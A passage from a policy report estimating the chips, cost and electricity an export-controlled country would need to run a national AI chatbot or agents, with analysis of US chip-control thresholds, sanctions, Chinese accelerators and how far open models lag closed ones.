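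For the largest models, even inference needs fast links between chips. Nearly every layer of K3 contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for a given token, so the chips constantly pass data to whichever others hold the right experts. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) simulated 192 ways of arranging the chips and their network. On average, communication took 89 per cent of the time, and the slowest arrangement took almost 16 times as long as the fastest. Thunder Compute, another cloud company, says that Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely linked accelerators for a production service.

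### A chatbot for ten million people

Suppose the ministry's chatbot proves popular and the government opens it to everyone. Ten million people each make ten requests a day, and each answer is 500 tokens, or about 375 words.

10 million users × 10 requests × 500 tokens = 50 billion tokens a day

50 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 580,000 tokens a second

The number of chips needed is the country's demand in tokens per second divided by the number of tokens one chip can generate per second. The most detailed public measurements are for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from January 2025 with 671 billion parameters. The measured rates should also hold for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same size and structure but answers directly instead of writing out its reasoning first.

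The Chinese company Huawei sells CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 of its Ascend 910 AI chips. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured 1,943 output tokens a second per chip, with each user receiving about 20 a second. At that throughput per chip, the national service would need about 300 chips.

Most of the researchers worked for Huawei, which has an interest in a good result. They also had the model predict a token ahead and assumed that 70 per cent of these predictions would be right. But their figure is close to the 1,850 tokens a second that DeepSeek reported for its own service on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links made for China. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) later reported 2,400 tokens a second per Ascend chip.

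Three hundred chips would be enough only if requests arrived evenly around the clock and processing the prompts took no computing power. In a country with one time zone, most people would use the service during the same ten or so waking hours. If peak demand is 2.5 times the average, the service has to generate 1.45 million tokens a second, which takes about 745 chips.

Processing prompts would take additional chips, and DeepSeek's traffic can be used to estimate how many. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces the company's figures for 24 hours in February 2025, when users sent 608 billion tokens and received 168 billion. The server did not have to process 342 billion of the tokens sent, because it had saved the results from earlier requests that began with the same text. That left about 1.6 new prompt tokens for each output token. At the same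 ratio, the national service would have to process 2.3 million prompt tokens a second at its peak. Zuo and colleagues measured a prompt-processing speed of 5,655 tokens a second per chip, so the service would need another 405 chips.

The total is about 1,150 chips, or three CloudMatrix384 systems. DeepSeek's records provide a check on this estimate because they count all the machines the company used for both stages. It ran an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, for 168 billion output tokens. At that ratio, 50 billion tokens would need 540 chips on average and 1,350 at a peak of 2.5 times the average. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), which is about the speed in Huawei's test. The two estimates are similar even though the companies used different chips, and 1,350 is the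 safer one to use because it is based on a working service.

### How far the estimate could be off

DeepSeek and Huawei have some of the best engineers in the field, and a ministry probably would not match them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, continuously runs a benchmark called InferenceX using publicly available software. The test uses 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers and counts both in its totals, so only about a ninth of the reported tokens are output.

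SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a best result of 2,965 tokens a second per chip, of which about 330 are output. At that rate the service would need roughly 4,400 H200s at its peak. Much of the gap between this output rate and Huawei's comes from the long prompts. At Huawei's rates, a chip that had to process eight new prompt tokens for each output token would produce only about 520 output tokens a second, counting the time spent on prompts. The ministry could avoid some of this work by starting every prompt with the same instructions and reusing the saved results of processing them. In Huawei's tests, reusing 90 per cent of the prompt more than doubled the rate of prompt processing.

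The speed promised to each user makes a bigger difference. When SemiAnalysis required 50 tokens a second for every user, more than twice what DeepSeek's customers received, output on the H200 fell to about 110 tokens a second per chip, and at that rate the country would need about 13,000 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* shows an even steeper fall on the older chip, to 74 tokens a second including prompt tokens, so serving R1 on it at 50 tokens a second per user would not be feasible. A public service short of chips should therefore deliver answers at about 20 tokens a second, which is still faster than people read.

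It could also choose a smaller model. In the same test on the same H100, gpt-oss-120b processed 8,973 tokens a second, 120 times as many as R1, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*. About 1,000 of those were output tokens, so around 1,450 H100s could serve the country at peak demand, even with long prompts and 50 tokens a second for each user. Using B200s, the next generation of chip, would reduce the number to about 300, since each handles 44,489 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*.

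Older chips can do the work too, though less well. *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025), a cloud vendor's benchmark, records 1,674 output tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b on two A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. On output alone, about 1,700 A100s could meet the national peak. But the two chips were handling 128 requests at once, and the first word took 36 seconds on average to appear, so a usable service would need more chips.

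The hardware needed also depends on how the service is laid out. Because gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, a country using it would lose little by spreading its machines over many towns. A model the size of R1 works better in one place. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that each server produces more as additional servers share the model's experts. Part of the load could also move to people's own computers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that sending suitable questions to small models on local machines, and the rest to a data centre, would save 60 to 80 per cent of the energy, computation and cost. Those savings depend on users having fairly expensive laptops, which many clinics in a poor country lack.

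The software for serving a model improves quickly after the model's release, which favours countries that can wait. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reported a hundredfold improvement in serving DeepSeek V4 within 26 days. Much of this software is open source, so an excluded state can download the improvements along with the weights. It benefits less if few of the programmers who write the software own the kind of chips it uses.

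A plain chatbot for ten million people therefore needs between a few hundred recent chips and several thousand older ones, provided the government accepts modest speed and something smaller than the largest model.

### What the service would cost

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, which they call the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Each chip, with its share of the building and equipment, therefore costs $30,000 to $50,000 and draws 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts. At those rates, 1,350 chips would cost $40 million to $70 million and need about two megawatts. The less efficient service, with 4,400 chips, would cost $130 million to $220 million.

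Their order-of-magnitude estimate for domestic inference is tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It covers sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, not a chatbot for the public. The two estimates agree partly because the calculation here uses their price per chip. But the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, about $31,000 each, leads to much the same result.

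The running cost per user is low. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800. A government paying that for 1,350 chips around the clock would spend about $24 million a year, or $2.40 per daily user. It could spend less if, like DeepSeek, it used idle chips for other work at night. These are open-market prices, and a state under an embargo would pay more for whatever chips it could get.

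This hardware would cost a middle-income country as much as a hospital or a stretch of motorway, which is little more than one per cent of the cost of a frontier cluster. Under the abandoned Diffusion Framework, one buyer in a middle-tier country could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough to run the whole service the way DeepSeek would. A supplier that withheld only large clusters would still allow this kind of use.

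### When the users are agents

These estimates assume short answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies, and K3 always reasons first. If the average request took 2,500 tokens instead of 500, the country would need about five times as many chips.

Agents use far more tokens than plain answers do. An agent is a model that carries out a task, such as fixing a program or processing a batch of insurance claims, in many steps, using the result of each step to determine the next. The table below assumes that an agent uses 100 times as many tokens as a plain answer. It starts from the 1,350 chips derived from DeepSeek's records and increases everything in proportion.

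| Use | Tokens compared with plain answers | Chips | Capital cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 1× | 1,350 | $40–70 million | 2 MW |
| 1% of requests go to agents | 2× | 2,700 | $80–135 million | 4–5 MW |
| Every answer uses 2,500 tokens | 5× | 6,750 | $200–340 million | 9–12 MW |
| 10% of requests go to agents | 11× | 14,700 | $440–740 million | 19–26 MW |
| All requests go to agents | 100× | 135,000 | $4–7 billion | 180–240 MW |

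If one request in a hundred goes to an agent, the load doubles, and a government that could afford the chatbot could probably afford that too. If every request goes to an agent, the country needs more chips than are in the 100,000-accelerator cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. It would exceed the Diffusion Framework's allowance of 50,000 H100s once a little over a third of requests went to agents. Suppliers could then no longer deny the country a frontier-sized stock of chips without also restricting its everyday use of AI.

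The factor of 100 is an assumption, and agents could need less computing than the table suggests for several reasons. Much of what an agent reads at each step is text it has already read. In the real coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replays for its agent benchmark, the median input is 140,000 tokens, but a server with enough memory could reuse saved results for up to 99.2 per cent of a typical request. That would leave about 1,100 tokens to process, no more than an ordinary question with a guideline attached. An agent that mostly rereads therefore needs much less computing than one that writes 100 times as much.

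To benefit, the country needs chips with plenty of memory and fast links, and the newest hardware has a large advantage. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* compares agents running on the H200 with agents on Nvidia's GB300 system, which links 72 recent chips. The GB300 processed 11,814 tokens a second per chip, and the H200 processed 70. This overstates the difference between the chips, because the GB300 was handling about 48 sessions at once and the H200 about one. Still, agents would cost much more to run in a country limited to older accelerators than in the countries that supply the chips, and the gap would be wider than for a chatbot.

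An agent may also need a larger model than a chatbot does, because an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. A country that moved from gpt-oss-120b to K3 for this reason would need more computing power for each token and would also have more tokens to process. A few thousand chips can answer a whole country's questions, but if agents took over much of its office work, it could need as many chips as a leading developer uses for training. A nation's economic power could then come to depend on its stock of chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

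## The chips an excluded state can obtain

The chatbot for ten million people would need about 1,350 H100-class chips. That is a small order for the industry, but it still needs a supplier willing and legally able to fill it. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the accelerators on the open market. American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and these chips remain subject to the rules even after a foreign company builds them into its own server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the rules could separate training chips from inference chips, suppliers could sell only the inference chips.

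### How American rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could combine many small chips, each below the TPP limit. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) combines the two measures as follows.

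| TPP | Performance density at which the chip escapes control |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | Below 3.2 |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | Below 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | None |

Other chips, such as those in gaming cards, are exempt from this control if their TPP is below 4,800. The November 2026 rule changed which destinations need a licence, but Holland & Knight mention no change to these numbers.

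The Bureau has redrawn the limits several times because Nvidia kept designing chips to fit under them. The first limits, set in October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links. According to Tom's Hardware, it was clear by late 2023 that Chinese companies could train models on the H800 without significant problems. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped link speed as a criterion and added performance density, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes. Nvidia then cut down its designs again to make the H20, L20 and L2.

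These thresholds don't cover memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chip generates text. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20, or any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed, to China and other arms-embargoed countries. In January 2026 the government added memory bandwidth to its published policy on China. Officials now consider sales case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026).

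The next table shows where some well-known chips fall. Several TPP values come from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and the memory figures for the H20, H200 and B300 come from MUFG's *Chip Wars* (2025). The rest follow from the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | Main market | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Position under the AI-chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
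| RTX A4000 | Workstations | 1,230 | 16 GB | 0.4 TB/s | Below the limits |
| L4 | Data-centre inference | 1,940 | 24 GB | 0.3 TB/s | Controlled |
| H20 | Chinese data centres | 2,370 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | Below the limits, but needs a licence since April 2025 |
| RTX 5090D | Gaming in China | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | Below the limits |
| A100 | Data centres | 4,990 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | Controlled |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,290 | 24 GB | 1 TB/s | Controlled |
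| H200 | Data centres | 15,830 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Controlled; case by case for China |
| B300 | Data centres | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | Controlled; presumed refusal for China |

The control covers chips far less powerful than those developers use for frontier training. Nvidia's L4, a small 72-watt card sold for inference and video, has about an eighth of the H100's processing power and too little memory for gpt-oss-120b. But its small die gives it a performance density of about 6.6, which puts it in the same control category as the H100.

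Gaming cards fall on both sides of the limit. The RTX 4090 exceeds it by about 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. For the RTX 5090D, Nvidia reduced the advertised speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations a second. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes a shortcut that doubles the total, so the TPP is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750, which is below the limit. Nvidia did not change the memory, so by the formula in the previous section the card could still write up to 115 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B, as many as the unrestricted version.

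### One chip for both jobs

A supplier can partly separate training a model from running it by selling chips like the H20, which is poor for training but good for inference. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but more memory and about a fifth more memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that processing power usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference.

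A developer can, however, compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them. About 670,000 H20s would match the arithmetic performance of 100,000 H100s. That many chips would be very expensive and hard to link, but limits on chip type would raise the price of training without ruling it out. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese developers could match American training clusters with the stronger H200 for only about 50 per cent more. The H200's larger memory makes it better than the H100 for inference, but it is also a training chip. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters consisted mainly of H100s, H200s and related chips.

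Newer training methods blur the distinction further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Much of the computation goes into generating those attempts, which is inference, so a chip that runs a clinic's chatbot well is also good for this stage of training.

The number of chips is a better guide to what a buyer can do, although it too leaves some overlap between running models and training them. DeepSeek has reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The national chatbot's 1,350 chips could repeat that training run in about three months if they were well connected and in one building. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and is well behind the frontier, and a frontier cluster in 2026 has roughly 75 times as many chips as the chatbot needs. A limit on the number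 of chips could therefore allow the chatbot and prevent frontier training. But a limit that allowed the chatbot could not prevent training at the scale that Scher and colleagues want to ban, because DeepSeek-V3's training exceeded their threshold.

Suppliers could reduce the overlap by allowing only small clusters in separate places, too poorly linked for a large training run. But the largest open models would not fit on clusters that small. Kimi K3 needs at least 20 H100s just to hold its weights, more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave uninspected.

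### What each kind of state can buy

For Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, the AI-chip limits matter little because wider sanctions cover much simpler hardware. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send Russia practically any electronics or computers on its control list, which includes ordinary processors and computers. It later extended the requirement to many unlisted goods, identified by customs code, and officials normally refuse the licences. The European Union and other American allies have similar bans. The American embargoes on Iran and Cuba cover nearly all goods. Exceptions let private citizens in these countries obtain some consumer devices, such as phones and laptops, but generally do not cover government servers. For North Korea, a 2017 UN Security Council resolution, which also binds China and Russia, bans the supply of machinery and electrical equipment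 in two broad customs categories that include computers and chips.

The rules in force for these four states restrict more than frontier training compute. A ministry in any of them could not normally buy even a room of ordinary servers from an American supplier. Governments imposed the sanctions over wars, nuclear weapons and other disputes, and did not design them as AI policy, but clinics there still face their combined effect.

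bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that the Nvidia A4000 was the most widely used accelerator among surveyed Russian companies. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below every AI-chip limit, so a rule aimed only at powerful AI chips would let Nvidia sell it freely. Instead, Russian companies depend on hardware obtained by evading sanctions. Sanctions enforcement is far from complete, and use of accelerators in Russian clouds rose by 507 per cent in a year. But these buyers lose the manufacturer's support and cannot count on the next delivery.

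Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo face the AI-chip rules but not a general trade embargo. Their ministries cannot normally buy H100s, or even L4s, but they can still buy ordinary servers, gaming cards below 4,800 TPP, and high-end Apple computers with enough memory for gpt-oss-120b. A hospital in one of these states could therefore run a useful model on hardware it can lawfully buy, though a service for the whole country would be much harder to run.

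All these states might rent computing power abroad. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence above 12 million TPP, which is about 334 of Nvidia's B200s, according to the National Law Review. The previous section estimated that about 300 B200s could run gpt-oss-120b for ten million people, so a whole country's chatbot could just fit under the limit. But Holland & Knight report that the Bureau also requires a licence if an entity from one of these countries remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. To avoid this requirement, the ministry would have to rent no more than half of a larger facility, and sanctions might still forbid the owner to serve it.

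China can apply for better chips than the other arms-embargoed states. The H200, which officials may now approve for China, has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But total exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has sold in the United States, measured by processing power. The exporter must also show that sales will not delay American orders, and an American laboratory must test each shipment. The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases. The Institute for Progress reports that regulators banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another reduced Nvidia chip, apparently to help domestic manufacturers.

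The middle states have fewer legal obstacles. India and Poland can buy advanced chips without a licence for most purposes now that the Diffusion Framework is gone. Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and others among the roughly 40 countries that already needed licences before November 2026 have generally had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's parent company is in an arms-embargoed state. Officials review sales to the five countries added in November, such as Brazil and Malaysia, case by case. A request for a thousand chips for public services would probably succeed in most of these places, though a licence takes time and officials can refuse it.

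The chips that states outside a future supplier club could buy would depend on the club's rules. If the club copied the current American limits, these states could still buy gaming cards and ordinary processors, which is more than the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would guarantee them.

### Chinese accelerators

For now, China is the obvious alternative supplier. Its leading AI chip in late 2025 was Huawei's Ascend 910C. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives it a TPP of 12,032, about three quarters of the H200's, and a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second, about two thirds of the H200's. The best chips from two other Chinese companies, Cambricon and Hygon, were weaker. Huawei's results with DeepSeek-R1 indicate that the 910C would be good enough for a public chatbot.

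AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend AI chips, well short of Chinese demand. It reported that Huawei was not yet exporting the chips and was unlikely to until it had met demand at home. This contradicted David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had warned that China was already exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek models to developing countries. The Institute for Progress estimated that China's AI chip production was only 1 to 4 per cent of America's in 2025 and would be 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. Both sources opposed selling advanced Nvidia chips to China, and low estimates of Chinese supply supported their case.

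The main bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). China produced little of this memory, and American rules restrict imports. AI Frontiers reported forecasts that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless the company found new supplies of memory. But the Institute for Progress cited a forecast that Huawei's Chinese manufacturer would increase production of the processors themselves by about 2.75 times that year. Both predictions could have been right, because finished accelerators need memory as well as processors.

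Huawei also cannot easily have its chips made abroad. American rules treat any chip made with modern manufacturing methods as a controlled AI chip unless someone can show otherwise. A foreign factory may be able to do so if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but an H100 has 80 billion. The November rule narrowed these options further for designers in China and other restricted countries, so an excluded state that designed its own accelerator would face the same difficulty.

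China could export small numbers of chips despite its own shortage, even while Huawei had too few to compete in the world market. The chatbot for ten million people would need about 1,150 Ascend chips at the speeds Huawei measured, or 0.14 per cent of Huawei's estimated output in 2025. Beijing could supply enough for several friendly governments to run public chatbots without much effect on its own developers. It would decide which states received chips, and might want something in return.

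Open models run on these chips, though with more effort. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, has a plug-in for Ascend, and Huawei adapts popular Chinese models itself. The Institute for Progress says that Huawei's software malfunctions often and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. These malfunctions are a bigger problem in training, where one failure can halt thousands of chips, than in inference, where a server can restart without disturbing the others. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware. In practice, Huawei's chips are more limited to inference than their specifications suggest.

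American law can deter other countries from buying advanced Chinese chips. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies everywhere that using these chips, including several of Huawei's Ascend chips, could violate American export controls. The warning gives a Malaysian bank more reason for caution than an Iranian ministry, which is already cut off from American suppliers and has much less to lose.

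### Chips already in the country

An excluded state can also keep using the chips it already owns, since export controls do not switch them off. Cloud companies still rent out A100s that are several years old. The Institute for Progress estimates that developers have used each recent generation of chips for frontier training for about four years, and chips can go on running models after that. But some chips fail each year, and a state without access to spare parts would have to take some machines apart to repair others. Smuggling adds to the supply. AI Frontiers cites reports that tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

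Ordinary processors can also run models. A recent server processor with twelve memory channels can read about 460 gigabytes a second from memory, a seventh of an H100's rate. This gives the following upper limits on generation speed for one user, with the weights stored at 4 bits.

| Model | Memory for weights | Ceiling on an ordinary server processor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.5 GB | 184 tokens/s |
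| Gemma 4 31B | 15.5 GB | 30 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 336 GB | 25 tokens/s |

Actual speeds would be well below these limits, but gpt-oss-120b could still write faster than people read. Ordinary processors' main weakness is slow arithmetic, so they take much longer to process a long prompt and gain less from serving many people at once. These drawbacks would be acceptable for a hospital but probably not for a whole country. If each server wrote 100 tokens a second in total, the national chatbot would need about 14,500 servers at peak use.

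### Where the world's AI chips are

Most countries have few AI chips even without an embargo. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins studied the public clouds of large providers in 2024 and found cloud data centres in only 39 countries and accelerators in only 30 of them. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with accelerators. A later count from Oxford, which the New York Times published in June 2025, found AI data centres in 32 countries.

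Lehdonvirta and colleagues divided countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training, the "Compute South" has chips suited mainly to inference, and the "Compute Desert" has no accelerators in public clouds. A narrow denial would leave an excluded state in the Compute South. Most countries in the desert are there because cloud companies saw too few paying customers, so lifting export controls would not bring accelerators to a country like Haiti.

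The count leaves out machines that governments, universities and companies keep for themselves, so a country in the "compute desert" may still have some chips. It also doesn't measure how many chips each country has. Gomes cites Epoch AI, a research institute, which puts the United States' share of the world's accelerator-cluster performance at about three quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. All other countries share the remaining tenth.

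### Memory and electricity

A state with permission and money may still have to wait for memory. A few companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make both the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use and most ordinary memory. As they shifted production towards AI chips, ordinary memory became scarce too, and its price rose steeply from late 2025. That December, Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. The shortage raises the cost of running large models on ordinary processors, because these models need a lot of memory. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs at least 336 gigabytes for its weights alone. Large cloud companies can reserve supplies years ahead, so a ministry that buys a few hundred servers has to buy from what remains.

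A chatbot needs little electricity. The chatbot service for ten million people needs about two megawatts, less than a thousandth of peak demand even in Cuba (roughly 3,000 megawatts). Reliability is the harder problem. Cuba's national grid has collapsed several times since October 2024, and Iran has closed offices during summer power shortages. Only about a fifth of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have electricity. A data centre can run on generators, but its users also need power for their phones and for the network that connects them.

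If agents handled every request, the same service would need 180 to 240 megawatts, or 6 to 8 per cent of Cuba's peak demand. Cuba's government already cuts power to whole provinces for hours at a time, so it would have to divert that electricity from other users.

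## How much everyday work locally run models can do

A country with enough chips and electricity to run a public chatbot still needs a model that is good enough for what people ask of it. The best evidence of what people ask comes from OpenAI, which can analyse the messages they send to ChatGPT.

### What people ask

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated classifier to sort messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts by topic. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent of use. Practical guidance, such as a workout plan or help with schoolwork, accounted for about 29 per cent of messages, according to the United Nations University, and tutoring alone for about 10 per cent. Requests for information, such as recipes or current events, had grown from 14 to 24 per cent. Writing had fallen from 36 to about 24 per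 cent but was still the main use at work. About two thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate or comment on text the user supplied. Programming made up only 4.2 per cent of messages.

Most messages were unrelated to paid work, so a country that lost access would lose personal benefits as well as office productivity. Economists have estimated that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid for it.

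These figures leave out much of the programming that companies do through other products. We can also learn little from them about Russia, Iran or North Korea, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Still, pupils there probably need much the same help with fractions as pupils elsewhere.

### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026. The lag averaged four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

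To measure the time lag, Epoch compared the best open model available on each day with earlier leading models, and found the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It treated an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This test is lenient, because an open model can pass it even if it is probably the weaker of the two. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

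Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored about 152. That was above GPT-5's score of 150 from August 2025 but below the 153 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached on 18 November 2025. On scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The margin of error on its score runs from 148 to 159, so the lenient test can give a shorter lag.

Epoch gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open developers tune their models more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their most capable models.

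An excluded state with little hardware will be more than four months behind. K2.6 has about a trillion parameters and needs a server full of accelerators. The much smaller gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, more than 18 points below the best closed model of April 2026, though gpt-oss-120b was eight months old by then.

Epoch AI also measured the lag for models that fit on a single high-end gaming card costing under $2,500, using data up to August 2025. It assumed 4-bit weights and room for an 8,000-token conversation, which limited the models to about 28 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte card and 40 billion on a 32-gigabyte one. It fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small models and another to the scores of the best models of any size, then measured the distance between the lines in months.

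The lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures based on test questions. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was about 12 months. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for specific benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in real use than on the tests. For instance, the smaller gpt-oss-20b got 62 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 60 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, but LM Arena's voters rated Claude higher. Another likely reason is that a small model can store fewer facts. This weakness does not show on a test that supplies all the necessary information in the question, but it may show when a user asks about an obscure medicine.

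On Epoch's newer index, Alibaba's hosted version of a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a 32-gigabyte card, scored about 145 in February 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, scored 142, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147. By this rough comparison, the lag was 10 to 12 months. The estimate rests on one model and has a wide margin of error, so it does not show that the lag has grown.

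A lag matters less for work that older models already did well. For most of the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which helped users with their letters and homework. Its November 2024 version scores about 129 on Epoch's benchmark index, 11 points below gpt-oss-120b, which a ministry can now run on a single H100.

### A test on a million questions

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested more directly whether local models can handle what people ask. They gave more than 20 models about a million queries, each with no follow-up. Half were messages people had sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and a few per cent were exam questions.

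In the study, the best local model of 2023 could handle 23.2 per cent of the queries, the best of 2024 48.7 per cent, and the best of 2025 71.3 per cent. The study counted a model as local if it had no more than 20 billion active parameters. That definition includes gpt-oss-120b, the best local model of 2025, although it needs a desktop computer with far more memory than most people's computers have.

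Part of the rise therefore came from hardware. They chose a machine with 24 gigabytes of memory for 2023 and one with 128 for 2025. They also appear to have used a base version of the 2023 model, Mistral's Mixtral, which its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions. If so, the 23.2 per cent understates what people could do with local models that year.

Their most quoted result is that local models can answer 88.7 per cent of queries. They counted a query as answered if any of the 20 or more models got it right. The individual models they highlight averaged from 49.6 per cent (Qwen3-4B) to 71.4 per cent (gpt-oss-120b).

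Scoring only the best of many answers rewards luck as well as ability. One of the exams offers ten options for each question. If 20 models guessed at random, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Real models do much better than chance, and they often make the same mistakes, so luck explains only part of the 88.7 per cent. But a nurse with 20 different answers would still need to know which one to trust. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulate a system that divides questions between local machines and a data centre, choosing one model for each question. When it chooses wrongly, it falls back on a larger open model, Qwen3-235B, so an excluded state would still need the data centre.

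The 71.4 per cent is itself an average of four very different results.

| Type of query | Number | Best single local model | Any local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chat messages | 500,000 | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| Reasoning problems | 500,000 | 64.9% | 88.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 12,000 | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Graduate-level exam questions | 26,500 | 51.5% | 77.0% |

The average gives all four results equal weight, so the 26,500 graduate-level questions count as much as half a million chat messages. Weighting the results by number of queries would raise the average to about 76 per cent. The chat result matters most for ordinary use, and it is considerably higher than the unweighted average.

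The chat result, 88.9 per cent, is also the least certain, because most chat messages have no single correct answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had a language model compare each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, and counted a win or a tie as a success. Qwen3-235B was one of the best open models of mid-2025 but scored below GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The figure therefore measures how often a small open model matched or beat a large one, not how often its answer was right or as good as the best closed model's. For open-ended requests, the judge weighed accuracy together with helpfulness, conciseness and creativity, so an agreeable answer containing a mistake could still tie. A separate analysis in the same paper puts the chat result for August 2025 at 78.2 per cent.

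The results for gpt-oss-120b by occupation show how much the method of scoring matters.

| Field | Chat messages | Exam questions in many subjects | Graduate-level exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 93.4% | 90.6% | 72.8% |
| Education | 90.6% | 77.4% | 43.2% |
| Health practice | 88.9% | 78.8% | 48.0% |
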